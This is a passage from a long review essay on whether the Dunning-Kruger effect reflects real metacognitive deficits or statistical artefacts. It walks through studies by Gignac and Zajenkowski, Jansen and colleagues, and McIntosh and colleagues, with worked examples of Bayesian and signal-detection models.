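Feld and colleagues conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect exists, and it does in the sense that less skilled students really were more overconfident. This is good evidence against the idea that test luck explains everything, but it isn't evidence for the dual-burden account. In the IQ example, where the test is perfect and everyone judges their own ability equally well, each extra point of IQ goes with 0.7 points less overestimation, which is a steeper slope than they found. Students who all had an equally vague idea of their own ability could therefore have produced the Maastricht results.

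### Looking for a bend in the line

To test whether low scorers have less insight into their ability than other people, researchers need to look for a pattern that noise and bias wouldn't produce. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two such tests. If noise and bias explain the effect, a plot of self-ratings against scores should show a straight line with the points scattered evenly around it. If low scorers do have less insight, the points should be more scattered at the low end. The line should also be nearly flat among low scorers, because their self-ratings have little to do with their ability, and get steeper among high scorers.

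To check the scatter, Gignac and Zajenkowski used the Glejser test. They fitted a straight line, measured how far each person's self-rating was from it in either direction, and checked whether these distances changed as scores rose. To check for a bend, they added a squared term to the equation, which lets the line curve, and looked at whether the curve fitted better.

Their participants were 929 people from the general community. Each rated their own intelligence by marking one of 25 columns, in five groups labelled from "very low" to "very high", and took the Advanced Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. Neither statistical test found an effect. The distances from the line had a correlation of −0.05 with measured intelligence, too weak to distinguish from zero, and the relationship between self-rated and measured intelligence was almost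 perfectly straight. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the effect might exist for some skills but was probably much smaller than earlier work had suggested.

The LessWrong post *The Dunning-Kruger of disproving Dunning-Kruger* quoted the self-rating scale as baffling, and *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, by the philosopher Avram Hiller (2023), made a more precise complaint. Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted the scale's 25 columns into IQ scores from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Somebody who marked column 20 therefore got a self-rated IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred reaches. Hiller thought it more likely that this person meant about the 80th percentile, an IQ of around 112. Similarly, column 10 became an IQ of 85, when the person probably meant about 96. If so, the conversion made low scorers' overestimates look too small and high scorers' overestimates look too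 large.

Converting the columns in equal steps can't have affected either test, because both give the same answer in any units as long as the steps stay equal. But equal steps may not be right, and Hiller suggested stretching the ends of the scale to match the bell curve of IQ scores. In *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski reanalysed their data with this conversion and again found no effect. Hiller's broader point still holds, because whether a line looks straight depends heavily on whether the units are equal, and nobody knows whether the gap between "average" and "high" is the same size as the gap between "high" and "very high".

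A straight line is also compatible with the Dunning-Kruger effect as Feld and colleagues define it, which is that self-ratings rise too slowly with skill. Their analysis assumes that overconfidence falls by the same amount for each additional point of skill, which would make the line straight. Gignac and Zajenkowski define the effect as a bend in the line. The same data could easily show a line that is too shallow but doesn't bend, so the two papers may not conflict when people cite them as evidence for and against "the effect".

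The 2020 study also differs from the original research, which was about particular tasks and not general intelligence. Participants rated their own intelligence, and the researchers compared these ratings with their scores on a set of visual puzzles. This is a fair test of the popular belief that unintelligent people don't know they are unintelligent, but it tests Kruger and Dunning's proposal less directly.

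### Larger samples

Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden tried the same approach in 2023 on Add Health, a large national survey of young Americans, and found a small but statistically significant effect. One of the survey's two questions about intelligence asked people to compare themselves with others their age, with answers from "moderately below average" to "extremely above average". The lack of an "extremely below average" option might by itself flatten the line at the low end. In any case, letting the line curve improved the fit by only 1.1 per cent.

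Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used much richer data from a study that has followed people born in Britain during one week of 1970. For 4,429 of them, the researchers combined the results of up to 18 tests, taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, into one measure of ability. They combined the children's answers to seven questions about how clever they thought they were, and how good at subjects such as mathematics, into another. The two measures correlated at 0.50, well above the usual 0.30, which fits the idea that the usual figure is low partly because of crude measurement.

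Here the line did bend. Self-ratings rose slowly with ability among children of low ability and more than three times as fast among the most able. (In standard deviations, the fitted curve has a slope of about 0.25 in the middle of the bottom quarter and about 0.85 in the middle of the top quarter.) Girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than boys of the same ability, but the bend was similar for both.

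Adamecz and colleagues say that the bend improved the fit by 10 per cent. This is a relative improvement, because a straight line explained 25.0 per cent of the variation in self-ratings and the curve explained 27.6 per cent. For a child two standard deviations below average, the straight line in their equations predicts that she will overrate herself by 1.0 standard deviation relative to her classmates, and the curve predicts 1.25. The straight line therefore accounts for four-fifths of her overestimate. The bend is just as noticeable at the other end, where very able children underrate themselves by about half as much as the straight line predicts.

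The result held in many checks, including leaving out the highest and lowest scorers, but its size varied. When the researchers replaced their measures with percentiles, which changes the spacing between people but not their order, the relative improvement fell from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. Hiller's worry about units therefore applies here too. When they left out the top and bottom tenths and estimated separate curves for each sex, the bend for men was too small to distinguish from zero.

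Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, re-examined grammar and logical reasoning, two of the skills in the 1999 paper, with about 3,500 people in each of two samples. Gignac compared a straight line with a flexible curve that follows the data. The curve put low scorers' self-estimates at most 7 to 9 percentile points above the line, and did so for only about 0.2 per cent of participants, or roughly seven people in each sample, who all scored no better than guessing. Tests are also less reliable at the extremes, where Gignac put reliability at about 0.40, on a scale where 1 means that scores contain no luck. When a test can't tell very low scorers apart, their self-ratings can't rise with their scores, and the line will flatten whether or not they have any insight into their ability.

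Gignac concludes from this that nobody is ever likely to show that the effect is meaningful for an appreciable number of people. That is too strong if it means that low scorers don't overrate themselves much. Gignac's 7 to 9 points are measured from the fitted line, so they leave out any error the line already includes. All 21 points in the bottom row of the IQ example, for instance, would count as zero. But the 7 to 9 points do make it hard to believe in a large *extra* error that only low scorers make.

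Clearer Thinking ran both of the 2020 tests on its own data and reports that they confirmed the effect, but doubts whether the results reflect a "real" Dunning-Kruger effect. Together, these studies suggest that in large samples the line often bends slightly in the direction the dual-burden account predicts. The bend is small compared with the overestimation that noise and bias produce, and it depends on how researchers measure self-ratings and how well their tests work at the low end.

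Nedelec's 2025 twin study, whose abstract appears in a forum thread called *Do deniers of the Dunning-Kruger Effect thereby exhibit the DK Effect?*, compared 920 identical and fraternal twins to estimate how much of the variation in their errors about their own intelligence was due to genetic differences. Each error was self-rated intelligence minus measured IQ. Genetic differences accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation overall, around 30 per cent in the lower quarters of the IQ range and over 75 per cent in the top quarter. Nedelec suggests that this pattern could support metacognition as the mechanism behind the effect. But because measured IQ is part of the error calculation, any genetic influence on IQ also influences the errors. The study also found only a weak Dunning-Kruger effect, and it is unclear what can be learned from these percentages about anyone's insight.

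### Dunning's reply

In early 2022, McIntosh and Della Sala argued in *The Psychologist* that the Dunning-Kruger pattern comes from regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect. They accused researchers of "double-dipping", using the same test score both to rank people by ability and to measure how wrong they are about themselves. Someone who scores low through bad luck is then ranked as less able and also appears more overconfident than they are.

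Dunning replied the next month that researchers had already dealt with this. His main example was the Maastricht study, which sorted students by earlier grades and still found most of the effect. He also cited his own work with Ehrlinger and colleagues, which had corrected for unreliable tests. Feld and colleagues, who ran the Maastricht study, don't trust that correction. As they describe it, the correction divided the slope between overestimates and scores from a single test by the test's reliability. In their example, where luck is half the variance and the true slope is zero, this would turn a false slope of −0.5 into −1.

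Dunning then gave examples that don't involve sorting people into quarters. In one class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the test, and only three of those 36 realized it. This doesn't show that the students who failed were worse judges than the ones who passed, because if nearly everybody assumed they had passed, only the ones who failed would be wrong. After watching a video of their own performance, 17 of the 36 recognized that they had failed. So at least some of them knew enough to spot a bad attempt on video, and had presumably been too busy to notice during the test.

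He also argued that the effect is real whatever its cause, because "the pattern of self-misjudgements remains regardless of what may be producing it". In a study of more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or worse on an exam had expected a B− on average, and those who got an A had expected a B+. The weak students' overestimates could matter for their future patients even if they came only from vague self-knowledge and optimism.

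McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, answered that they had never denied the pattern, but had argued that it provides no real evidence for the dual-burden account. They complained that Dunning used "the effect" to mean the explanation in one part of his reply and the pattern in another. They agreed that the pattern shrinks but doesn't vanish when researchers stop double-dipping, which was why they had chosen height and weight as their example. A researcher can measure both almost perfectly, with no double-dipping, and short people will still rank higher for weight than for height.

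McIntosh and Della Sala have the better argument on this point. Showing that the pattern survives a better test rules out luck as its only cause, but it doesn't favour the dual-burden account over the simpler idea that everybody's self-knowledge is poor. Dunning is right, however, that poor self-knowledge is real and can have consequences. Much of this exchange is about the word "artefact", which suggests that nothing real lies behind the pattern.

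Dunning's strongest evidence that psychology plays a further part comes from a study of financial questions. One question asked how much £100 would become after 20 years at 5 per cent compound interest. The answer is £265, but some people assume the money grows by £5 every year and confidently say £200. People with no theory of how interest works are more aware that they don't know. Dunning reports that the effect is strongest among people with a systematic misconception of this kind, which would be odd if the effect were only statistical. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that mistaking a wrong rule for the right one can cause genuine overconfidence, but not that this is what usually happens when somebody does badly on a test. They thought a study by Jansen and colleagues, which compared models with and without a special weakness in low scorers, was a more promising way to find out.

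## Do poor performers miss their own mistakes?

In 2021, Jansen and colleagues tested the dual-burden account by comparing a mathematical model of it with a simpler one. They gave each of two tests from the 1999 paper to about 3,500 people and checked which model better matched what people said about their own scores. Both models assume that people estimate their scores sensibly, given what they believe. The simpler model assumes that everyone is equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, while the dual-burden model assumes that low scorers are worse at it.

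### Leaning on an expectation

Someone who has just finished a test can judge how well she did from her impression of the test and from how well she expected to do. The less she trusts that impression, the more sense it makes to rely on her expectation.

Suppose Nora and Omar each expect to get 12 out of 20 on a grammar quiz. After taking it, Nora has the impression that she got 6, and Omar that he got 18. Each averages the expectation and the impression, so Nora estimates 9 and Omar estimates 15. If their impressions are correct, Nora has overestimated by 3 and Omar has underestimated by 3. If both had expected 14, Nora would have been 4 too high and Omar only 2 too low, which is the lopsided pattern Kruger and Dunning found in 1999.

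Statisticians call the expectation a prior, and they call combining it with evidence Bayesian inference. Here people's reasoning, rather than luck on the test, pulls their estimates towards the middle. *Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real?* (Cobeta and Greenberg, 2024) gives the example of somebody who has never played darts. She has no reason to think she is better or worse than other beginners, so she guesses she is average. Three misses should lower her guess slightly, and a hundred terrible throws should convince her that she is bad at darts. Until then she will overrate herself, just as a talented beginner will underrate herself.

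There is some direct evidence that people lean on their expectations when judging how well they did. In *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2018) asked people to estimate their score on 20 law school admission questions before and after answering them. For people who got no feedback, the second estimate correlated 0.67 with the first and only 0.44 with their actual score. For people who learned after each question whether they had got it right, the second estimate correlated 0.03 with the first and 0.89 with their actual score. The groups had only about 50 people each, and some of the 0.67 may come from people wanting to be consistent with their first estimate. But expectations clearly mattered much less once people knew how they had done.

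### The model, step by step

The 2021 model starts from the Rasch model, a formula that testing researchers use to infer people's ability from their answers. It gives the probability that a person of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β, with both measured on the same scale:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

If a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent. The questions in these tests had five options, so the researchers added a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly, which raises the 50 per cent to 60.

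Jansen and colleagues suppose that test-takers use this formula on themselves. Nora begins with a prior, a bell curve of the abilities she thinks she might have. She looks back over her answers, updates the curve, and turns the result into an expected score. (This is slightly odd, because someone who knew which of her answers were right could simply count them. The model treats her estimate as a forecast from her ability.)

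The last ingredient is an error rate, e, the probability that she is mistaken about whether a given answer was right. At e = 0 she always knows, and at e = 0.5 she might as well toss a coin. The probability that she believes she got a question right is then:

P(believes right) = (1 − e) × P(right) + e × P(wrong)

In the model, a more optimistic prior raises the whole line on a chart of estimates against scores, while a higher error rate flattens it. The line flattens because Nora learns little about her ability from answers she can't judge, so she relies more on her prior.

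A simplified count, which leaves out the prior and the guessing, shows how the error rate flattens the line. Suppose everyone misjudges 40% of their answers (e = 0.4) on a 20-question test. Nora gets 5 right. She recognizes 3 of them and mistakes 6 of her 15 wrong answers for right ones, so she believes she got 9 right. Omar gets 15 right. He recognizes 9 of them and mistakes 2 of his 5 wrong answers for right ones, so he believes he got 11 right. Their scores differ by 10 and their estimates by 2, although they are equally good at judging their answers.

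### Letting the error rate fall with score

In the dual-burden account, Nora should be a worse judge of her answers than Omar. Jansen and colleagues built this into their second model by letting e fall steadily as the score rises. For grammar, the version that best fitted their data was:

e = 0.45 − 0.1 × (share of questions right)

The error rate is therefore 0.45 for someone who gets nothing right and 0.35 for someone who gets everything right. The table repeats the simplified count with both versions.

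| Questions right | Believed right if e is 0.4 for everyone | e if it falls with score | Believed right if e falls with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.425 | 9.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 15 | 11 | 0.375 | 11.25 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.35 | 13 |

The two versions differ by a quarter of a question at scores of 5 and 15, and by one question at 0 and 20. The gap is the square of the score's distance from 10, divided by 100. Nora overestimates by 4 questions when everyone has the same error rate and by 4.25 when low scorers are worse judges, so nearly all of her overestimate would occur even if low scorers were no worse at judging their answers.

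This is why the charts in the 1999 paper can't settle the argument. They show one average for each quarter of the group, and few people in any quarter have extreme scores. If the grammar scores roughly followed a bell curve, the two versions would differ by about a fifth of a question for the bottom quarter. To tell the two versions apart, researchers need to look at each score separately in a large group that includes some people who get almost everything wrong or almost everything right.

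The table also shows that the second version produces a bend in the line, which is what Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for. With a constant error rate, estimates rise by a fifth of a question for each extra right answer. With a falling error rate, they hardly rise near the bottom and rise about twice as fast near the top.

### The two large replications

Jansen and colleagues recruited people in June 2019 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and gave them the closest available versions of the original grammar and logic questions. Following rules they had set in advance, they excluded anyone who twice failed a check on the instructions or finished in under five minutes, so that the low scorers wouldn't just be people who weren't paying attention.

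| | Grammar | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.17 | 9.45 |
| Average estimate | 12.49 | 10.86 |
| Best-fitting e, same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best-fitting e, falling with score | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| BIC with the same e | 19,303 | 19,847 |
| BIC with falling e | 19,274 | 19,798 |

These people scored lower than the Cornell students, who had averaged 13.3 on grammar and 12.9 on logic, so there were more low scorers to study. Unlike the Cornell students, they overestimated their logic scores, by 1.4 questions on average, but they placed themselves at the 52nd percentile, which is about right.

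Vyse (2022), in *Yes, The Dunning-Kruger Effect Really Is Real*, points out that people who got 0 or 1 grammar questions right thought they had got about 12, and people who got all 20 right thought they had got about 16. If estimates rose in a straight line between those two points, people who got about 10 right would have estimated about 14. But the average estimate across the whole sample, whose average score was close to 10, was only 12.5, so estimates did not rise in a straight line with scores.

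BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each extra adjustable number, so lower is better. The model with a falling error rate has one extra number, but its BIC was still lower by 29 points on grammar and 49 on logic. Statisticians usually treat a difference of 10 as very strong evidence. A difference of 29 corresponds to odds of more than a million to one, if those are the only two models worth considering.

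Dunning cites this result as support for the original metacognitive explanation. Vyse, who had worried that his fondness for the effect was misleading him, found the result the most convincing evidence for it. He quotes *The Dunning-Kruger effect revisited*, a commentary published alongside the study, in which Mazor and Fleming (2021) concluded that neither a statistical artefact nor sensible reliance on a prior can fully explain the effect.

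### A clear result about a small difference

The odds measure how sure we can be that the second model fits better, not how much better it fits. With thousands of people, even a tiny improvement can be highly statistically significant.

Letting the error rate fall with score improved the model's predictions very slightly, reducing their total squared error by 1.0 per cent for grammar and 1.6 per cent for logic. The typical gap between the model's prediction and a person's estimate shrank from 3.76 to 3.74 questions for grammar, and from 3.97 to 3.94 for logic. Neither version of the model predicts individuals well. It accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in people's grammar estimates without this change and about 9 per cent with it.

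The researchers' earlier work also shows how hard the difference is to detect. Their 2018 paper compared the same two models on 226 people and found them nearly tied, with a BIC of 1,281.60 for the constant error rate and 1,282.26 for the falling one. The paper's text mistakenly calls the second figure lower. When they planned the 2021 study, they used pilot data to simulate samples of 4,000 people, and 15 to 18 per cent of the samples still failed to favour the dual-burden model.

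The Dunning-Kruger pattern comes mostly from what the two models share, which is that everyone judges their own answers poorly and relies on an expectation that is too high. The special weakness of low scorers adds a little to the pattern, with the largest effect on the few people at the very bottom.

It is also unclear whether that extra part comes from missing mistakes. In the model, Nora's estimate can stay close to her expectation because she can't tell which answers were wrong, or because she was already very sure of her expectation. Jansen and colleagues show that these two explanations produce almost the same chart. An error rate of 0.35 with an ordinary prior looks like an error rate of zero with a prior half as wide. They fixed the width of the prior and let the error rate vary because Kruger and Dunning's theory is about sensitivity to errors. They say their conclusions apply equally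 to either reading. Low scorers may therefore notice many of their mistakes but not revise their opinion of themselves much. The card-puzzle lesson of 1999 is better evidence, since low scorers there did revise their estimates once they could see what they had got wrong.

Guessing causes another problem, as it may have with the bend in Gignac's data. On a 20-question test with five options per question, a person who knows nothing will usually get between 1 and 7 right, and her estimate can't reflect that luck. This flattens the line at the bottom, so a model with a falling error rate will fit it better than one with a constant rate.

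A good grammarian who has to guess can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones any better than a poor one can. The low scorer may differ only in having to guess more often, so her failure to spot her mistakes is not necessarily evidence of a dual burden. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) measured people's confidence in each answer and rejected the dual-burden account, though they allowed that a factor like the one in Jansen and colleagues' model might explain a minor part of the pattern.

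The limits of the scale can also bend the line, though they are a less likely explanation here. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their grade out of 100 on a statistics exam after finishing the first half. Students who came within 3 points earned a bonus point. They modelled each prediction as the student's true grade plus random noise, and moved any prediction outside the scale back inside it. Magnus and Peresetsky concluded that the limits of the scale explain the effect without any psychology.

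But matching the students' curve closely required noise with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the students' actual errors had a standard deviation of 13. The limits of a scale should also flatten the line at both ends, but the curve that Jansen and colleagues fitted gets steeper at the top.

Dawson and de Meza (2026) dispute even the direction of the effect in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*. They argue that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability, because overrating yourself does less harm if you are able. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they reanalysed large replication datasets with a method that allows for randomness in both scores and self-estimates, and found that more able people were the most overconfident. Jansen and colleagues treat the score as the best available measure of ability and don't correct it for luck, so their result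 is open to this kind of challenge. But the reversal is hard to reconcile with the Maastricht study, where correcting for luck on the exam reduced the relationship between low grades and overestimation by only about a fifth.

### Are the unskilled being reasonable?

In both 2021 models, people are rational in the limited sense that they draw sensible conclusions from their beliefs. Even the low scorers in the dual-burden version reason correctly from poor evidence. Jansen and colleagues don't ask whether people's initial beliefs are reasonable.

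*Study Report* (Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) comes from the Clearer Thinking project whose simulations reproduced the Dunning-Kruger pattern from two assumptions. Greenberg and Cobeta gave 1,817 Americans a range of intelligence tasks and asked them how many of 100 random people of the same age and gender they would beat on an accurate IQ test. The bottom quarter said 63 on average, and the top quarter said 70.

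Greenberg and Cobeta then simulated groups of 1,000 people to see what would produce such a flat line. When each person's self-rating was their true IQ plus random noise, the trend stayed accurate, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 30 points, twice that of IQ itself. This is compatible with the noise-plus-bias account, because noise of that kind is unrealistic. It would make many people of average ability claim to be geniuses or severely impaired, but real people who are unsure of themselves give answers near the middle. The line flattened when the researchers moved every self-rating part of the way towards the average, and it almost exactly matched the real one when they also added 6 IQ points to every rating.

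The match shows that this explanation is sufficient, but Greenberg and Cobeta accept that Kruger and Dunning's explanation could still be true. They also asked about intelligence in general, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people notice mistakes on a task they have just done.

Greenberg and Cobeta are less sure that people are being rational. A beginner at darts can reasonably guess that they are close to average, but most adults have had years of evidence about how intelligent they are. Greenberg and Cobeta suspect that people adjust too little to this evidence, and suggest calling the tendency "Under Adjustment Bias". The 6 extra points are harder to justify, because they put the average person's self-estimate at about the 65th percentile.

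They also caution that errors in their IQ measure, which they estimate correlates at 0.75 with general intelligence, could have flattened the line. Such errors can't account for much of what they found. If everyone had known their own intelligence perfectly, the bottom quarter on such a test would have placed themselves at about the 23rd percentile on average, and the top quarter at about the 77th. The two groups actually placed themselves at the 63rd and 70th.

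The case for under-adjustment is weaker, because a flat line looks the same whether people ignore good evidence or never had any. Researchers can tell these apart only if they know what evidence people received. In the 2018 feedback experiment, people heard the result of every question and made good use of it. The weakest students in the class that Ehrlinger and colleagues describe didn't make good use of their exam marks, but a poor mark is easier to explain away than hearing "wrong" straight after an answer.

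## Confidence measured answer by answer

Jansen and colleagues inferred how well people could judge their answers from each person's single estimate of how many they had got right. One estimate can't show this ability directly, because it may be accurate by luck. Suppose Nora and Omar each get 12 out of 20 on a quiz and each estimate 12. Their estimates are equally accurate, but Nora knows which 12 she got right, while Omar has no idea how he did. He guesses a bit over half, and would have guessed the same if he had got 5.

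Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that someone who rates herself far too highly may be unable to see how badly she did, or may be reluctant to give herself a low rating. They recommend asking people after every answer how confident they are. McIntosh and colleagues did this in 2022 to test the dual-burden account.

### From d′ to metacognitive efficiency

Their method comes from signal detection theory, which measures how well someone can tell two things apart when the evidence is noisy. For example, Nora answers a long series of puzzles, each with two possible answers, A and B. Each puzzle gives her a strong or weak impression of which answer is right, and she picks the answer it favours. Sometimes the impression is misleading.

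The measure d′ ("d-prime") shows how good her impressions are. It depends on how often she answers A when A is right (H) and how often she answers A when B is right (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Because d′ uses both proportions, a habit of choosing A doesn't count as skill. Someone who only guesses has a d′ of 0. If Nora gets 69 per cent of the puzzles right and has no preference for either letter, H is 0.69, F is 0.31, and her d′ is about 1. Omar gets 84 per cent right, so his d′ is about 2.

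After each puzzle, Nora and Omar also say whether they are sure of their answer. Suppose both use their impressions as well as possible, saying "sure" only when an impression was strong, and agree on how strong it has to be. Over 100 puzzles, they would do roughly as follows.

| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 69 | 84 |
| Right answers they were sure of | 31 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 31 | 16 |
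| Wrong answers they were sure of | 7 | 2 |
| d′ | 1 | 2 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) | 1 | 2 |
| Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ ÷ d′) | 1 | 1 |

Omar is right on 50 of the 52 answers he is sure of, while Nora is right on 31 of the 38 she is sure of. Omar therefore has higher metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

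Meta-d′ puts sensitivity on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ a person would need to separate their right answers from their wrong ones as well as they do, if they made the best possible use of their impressions. Nora and Omar do make the best possible use of theirs, so for each of them meta-d′ equals d′.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what the person's task performance would allow. Nora and Omar both have an efficiency of 1. Nora is worse than Omar at telling her right answers from her wrong ones, but only because the puzzles gave her weaker impressions. If Omar's confidence separated his right answers from his wrong ones no better than Nora's does, his meta-d′ would be 1 and his efficiency 0.5. He would be weak at judging himself, because he would be losing half of the information he used to answer the puzzles.

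Fleming and Lau use an extreme case to explain why researchers need both measures. If someone answers entirely at random, her right answers are luck, and self-awareness can't help her pick them out. Her sensitivity must therefore be zero, however well she can judge her own thinking.

The last measure, metacognitive bias, is how confident a person is in general. McIntosh and colleagues took each person's average confidence when right and average confidence when wrong, then averaged the two, so that nobody would count as more confident just for having more right answers. A person can have high sensitivity and still be badly overconfident. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who gets 60 per cent of her answers right and says she is 90 per cent sure whenever she is right and 80 per cent sure whenever she is wrong. Her confidence is far too high overall, but you could tell from it exactly which answers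 were wrong.

### The design of the 2022 study

The study was a Registered Report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. It had 151 valid participants, all current or former university students and most from Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants had to work out the rule and choose the missing shape. The puzzles originally had four options each, but the researchers cut these to two so they could calculate d′. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds, and participants had to choose an answer even if they were guessing.

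Participants first did 48 puzzles without rating their confidence. The researchers used these puzzles only to rank participants by skill. Participants then did 90 different puzzles, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). Finally, they estimated how they would rank among 100 Edinburgh students on those 90 puzzles, and their score on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

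Splitting the puzzles limits regression to the mean, much as sorting the Maastricht students by their earlier grades does, because bad luck on the first 48 puzzles doesn't carry over to the other 90. People's ranks on the two sets correlated at 0.75, so the first set was a good measure of skill. The split doesn't remove the regression caused by people having only a vague idea of how they did.

The Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared anyway. More skilled people overestimated themselves less, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and errors in estimated rank, and −0.43 between skill and errors in estimated score. On average, people put themselves at the 58th percentile but underestimated their scores, guessing 62 when the true average was 78. As a result, the best performers' guesses were further from their true scores than the worst performers' were. McIntosh and colleagues suspect that people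 hadn't allowed for improving with practice, since the average on the first 48 puzzles was only 56.

### Less able to tell, and less sure

The table shows how the three measures of metacognition correlated with skill on the first 48 puzzles and with d′ on the other 90.

| | Skill (first 48 puzzles) | d′ (other 90 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −0.12 | −0.13 |
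| General confidence | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Poor performers were clearly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But meta-d′ was about equal to d′ across the whole range, so they did this about as well as anyone could with the same impressions of the puzzles. Neither correlation between performance and efficiency is distinguishable from zero, and both are slightly in the direction of poor performers being *more* efficient.

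The efficiency result could hide a real weakness among poor performers. Efficiency is a ratio with d′ as the denominator, so a person whose d′ comes out too low by chance will get too high a ratio. The correlation with the first 48 puzzles is less affected by this problem and is almost the same. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.05, so if efficiency does rise with skill, the relationship is probably very weak. The researchers also excluded six people with extreme ratios, but all six were low performers whose ratios were too high, so including them would have made low performers look more efficient.

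Poor performers were also less confident than good ones. Everyone was about equally unsure when they were wrong, with average ratings below 2.5. The difference was in the right answers, where good performers were much more confident, while the poorest performers were hardly more confident than the best performers were when wrong. This is not how people usually imagine the Dunning-Kruger effect. The poorest performers stood out less for being sure of their mistakes than for failing to recognize their successes. (Part of the link between performance and general confidence is automatic, because better impressions are also stronger. In the invented example, averaging the rates for right and wrong answers makes Omar "sure" 37 per cent of the time and Nora 33 per cent, even though they use the same cut-off.)

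It is harder to say whether poor performers were unsure *enough*. The worst of them did barely better than guessing but gave an average confidence rating of about 2.3, close to the middle of the scale. If a rating of 1 means "I am guessing", they were overconfident. McIntosh and colleagues reject this reading because the best performers also averaged 2.3 when they were wrong. They suggest that people may use 1 to mean they are confident their answer is wrong.

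They may be right, but the scale can't show whether they are. Fleming and Lau note that if someone gives an answer a 70 per cent chance of being right, you can check whether such answers are right 70 per cent of the time, whereas a rating of 4 has no meaning outside the experiment. The ratings show that poor performers were less confident than good performers, but not whether they were as unsure as they should have been.

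*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, a later study, reports the same pattern on a test of factual knowledge. People who knew less gave low confidence ratings to all their answers, including the right ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. But they weren't biased towards overconfidence.

A method that doesn't use d′ also gives some support for the efficiency result. Somatori and Kunisato (2022), in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, object that signal detection only works for two-choice tasks and assumes equal variances, an assumption that often fails. They gave 78 students four-option questions on general knowledge and on pictures they had seen earlier, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They estimated each person's chance of getting each question right, then measured how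 closely confidence followed that chance after allowing for general over- or underconfidence. This measure of metacognitive ability didn't correlate with how well people did on the questions, but it did correlate between the two tasks, which suggests it measures something real about a person. A second experiment gave similar but weaker results.

McIntosh and Della Sala cite a study by Nuhfer and colleagues, who tested more than a thousand people in science faculties, from new undergraduates to professors, and had them rate their competence in many separate areas. Professors' errors in rating themselves had a narrower range than undergraduates', but the less skilled weren't systematically overconfident. Dunning objects that the researchers then sorted people into crude groups, such as those who were more than 20 points overconfident, which discarded much of the detail. He says his own team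 has found the original effect using similarly detailed ratings.

### What the path analysis found

Poor performers could be worse at judging their answers but overestimate themselves for some other reason. To test whether poor judgment is the reason, McIntosh and colleagues used path analysis, which splits a correlation between two variables into the routes that connect them. In one such route, skill goes with better performance, which goes with less overestimation. Multiplying the strengths of those two links gives the route's contribution to the correlation.

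The researchers included four routes by which skill could affect errors in self-estimates: performance, sensitivity, efficiency and general confidence. A negative number means the route contributes to the Dunning-Kruger pattern, and a positive number means it works against the pattern. For estimated scores, the researchers dropped routes that were too weak to distinguish from zero, following a rule they had set in advance, so the table gives the results before and after those routes were dropped.

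| Route | Errors in rank | Errors in score, all routes | Errors in score, two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.69 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Sensitivity | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Efficiency | 0.00 | −0.06 | dropped |
| General confidence | 0.04 | 0.04 | dropped |
| Total | −0.54 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

For errors in rank, performance produced the whole pattern, and the metacognitive measures slightly reduced it. McIntosh and colleagues reached the same conclusion about errors in score, but on much weaker evidence. With all the routes included, the metacognitive ones made up about two-fifths of the total, in the direction the dual-burden account predicts, and no single route was distinguishable from zero. The sensitivity route changed sign when the researchers dropped the other two metacognitive routes, which can easily happen when measures overlap this much. Efficiency is sensitivity divided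 by d′, and d′ correlated 0.99 with performance, so there is little independent information to separate the measures.

McIntosh and colleagues also tried a model in which performance was the only route from skill to error, and strongly preferred it because it had a much lower AIC, a score similar to BIC for which lower is better. For errors in rank, AIC was 2,748 for this model and 5,633 for the one it replaced. But AIC can only compare models of the same data. These models also have to predict each metacognitive measure from skill, so dropping a measure left less to predict. AIC fell by about 1,270 to 1,440 for every measure dropped, whichever one it was. The simple model does fit well, in that skill didn't help predict people's errors once their performance was known. But the large difference in AIC isn't evidence against a role for metacognition.

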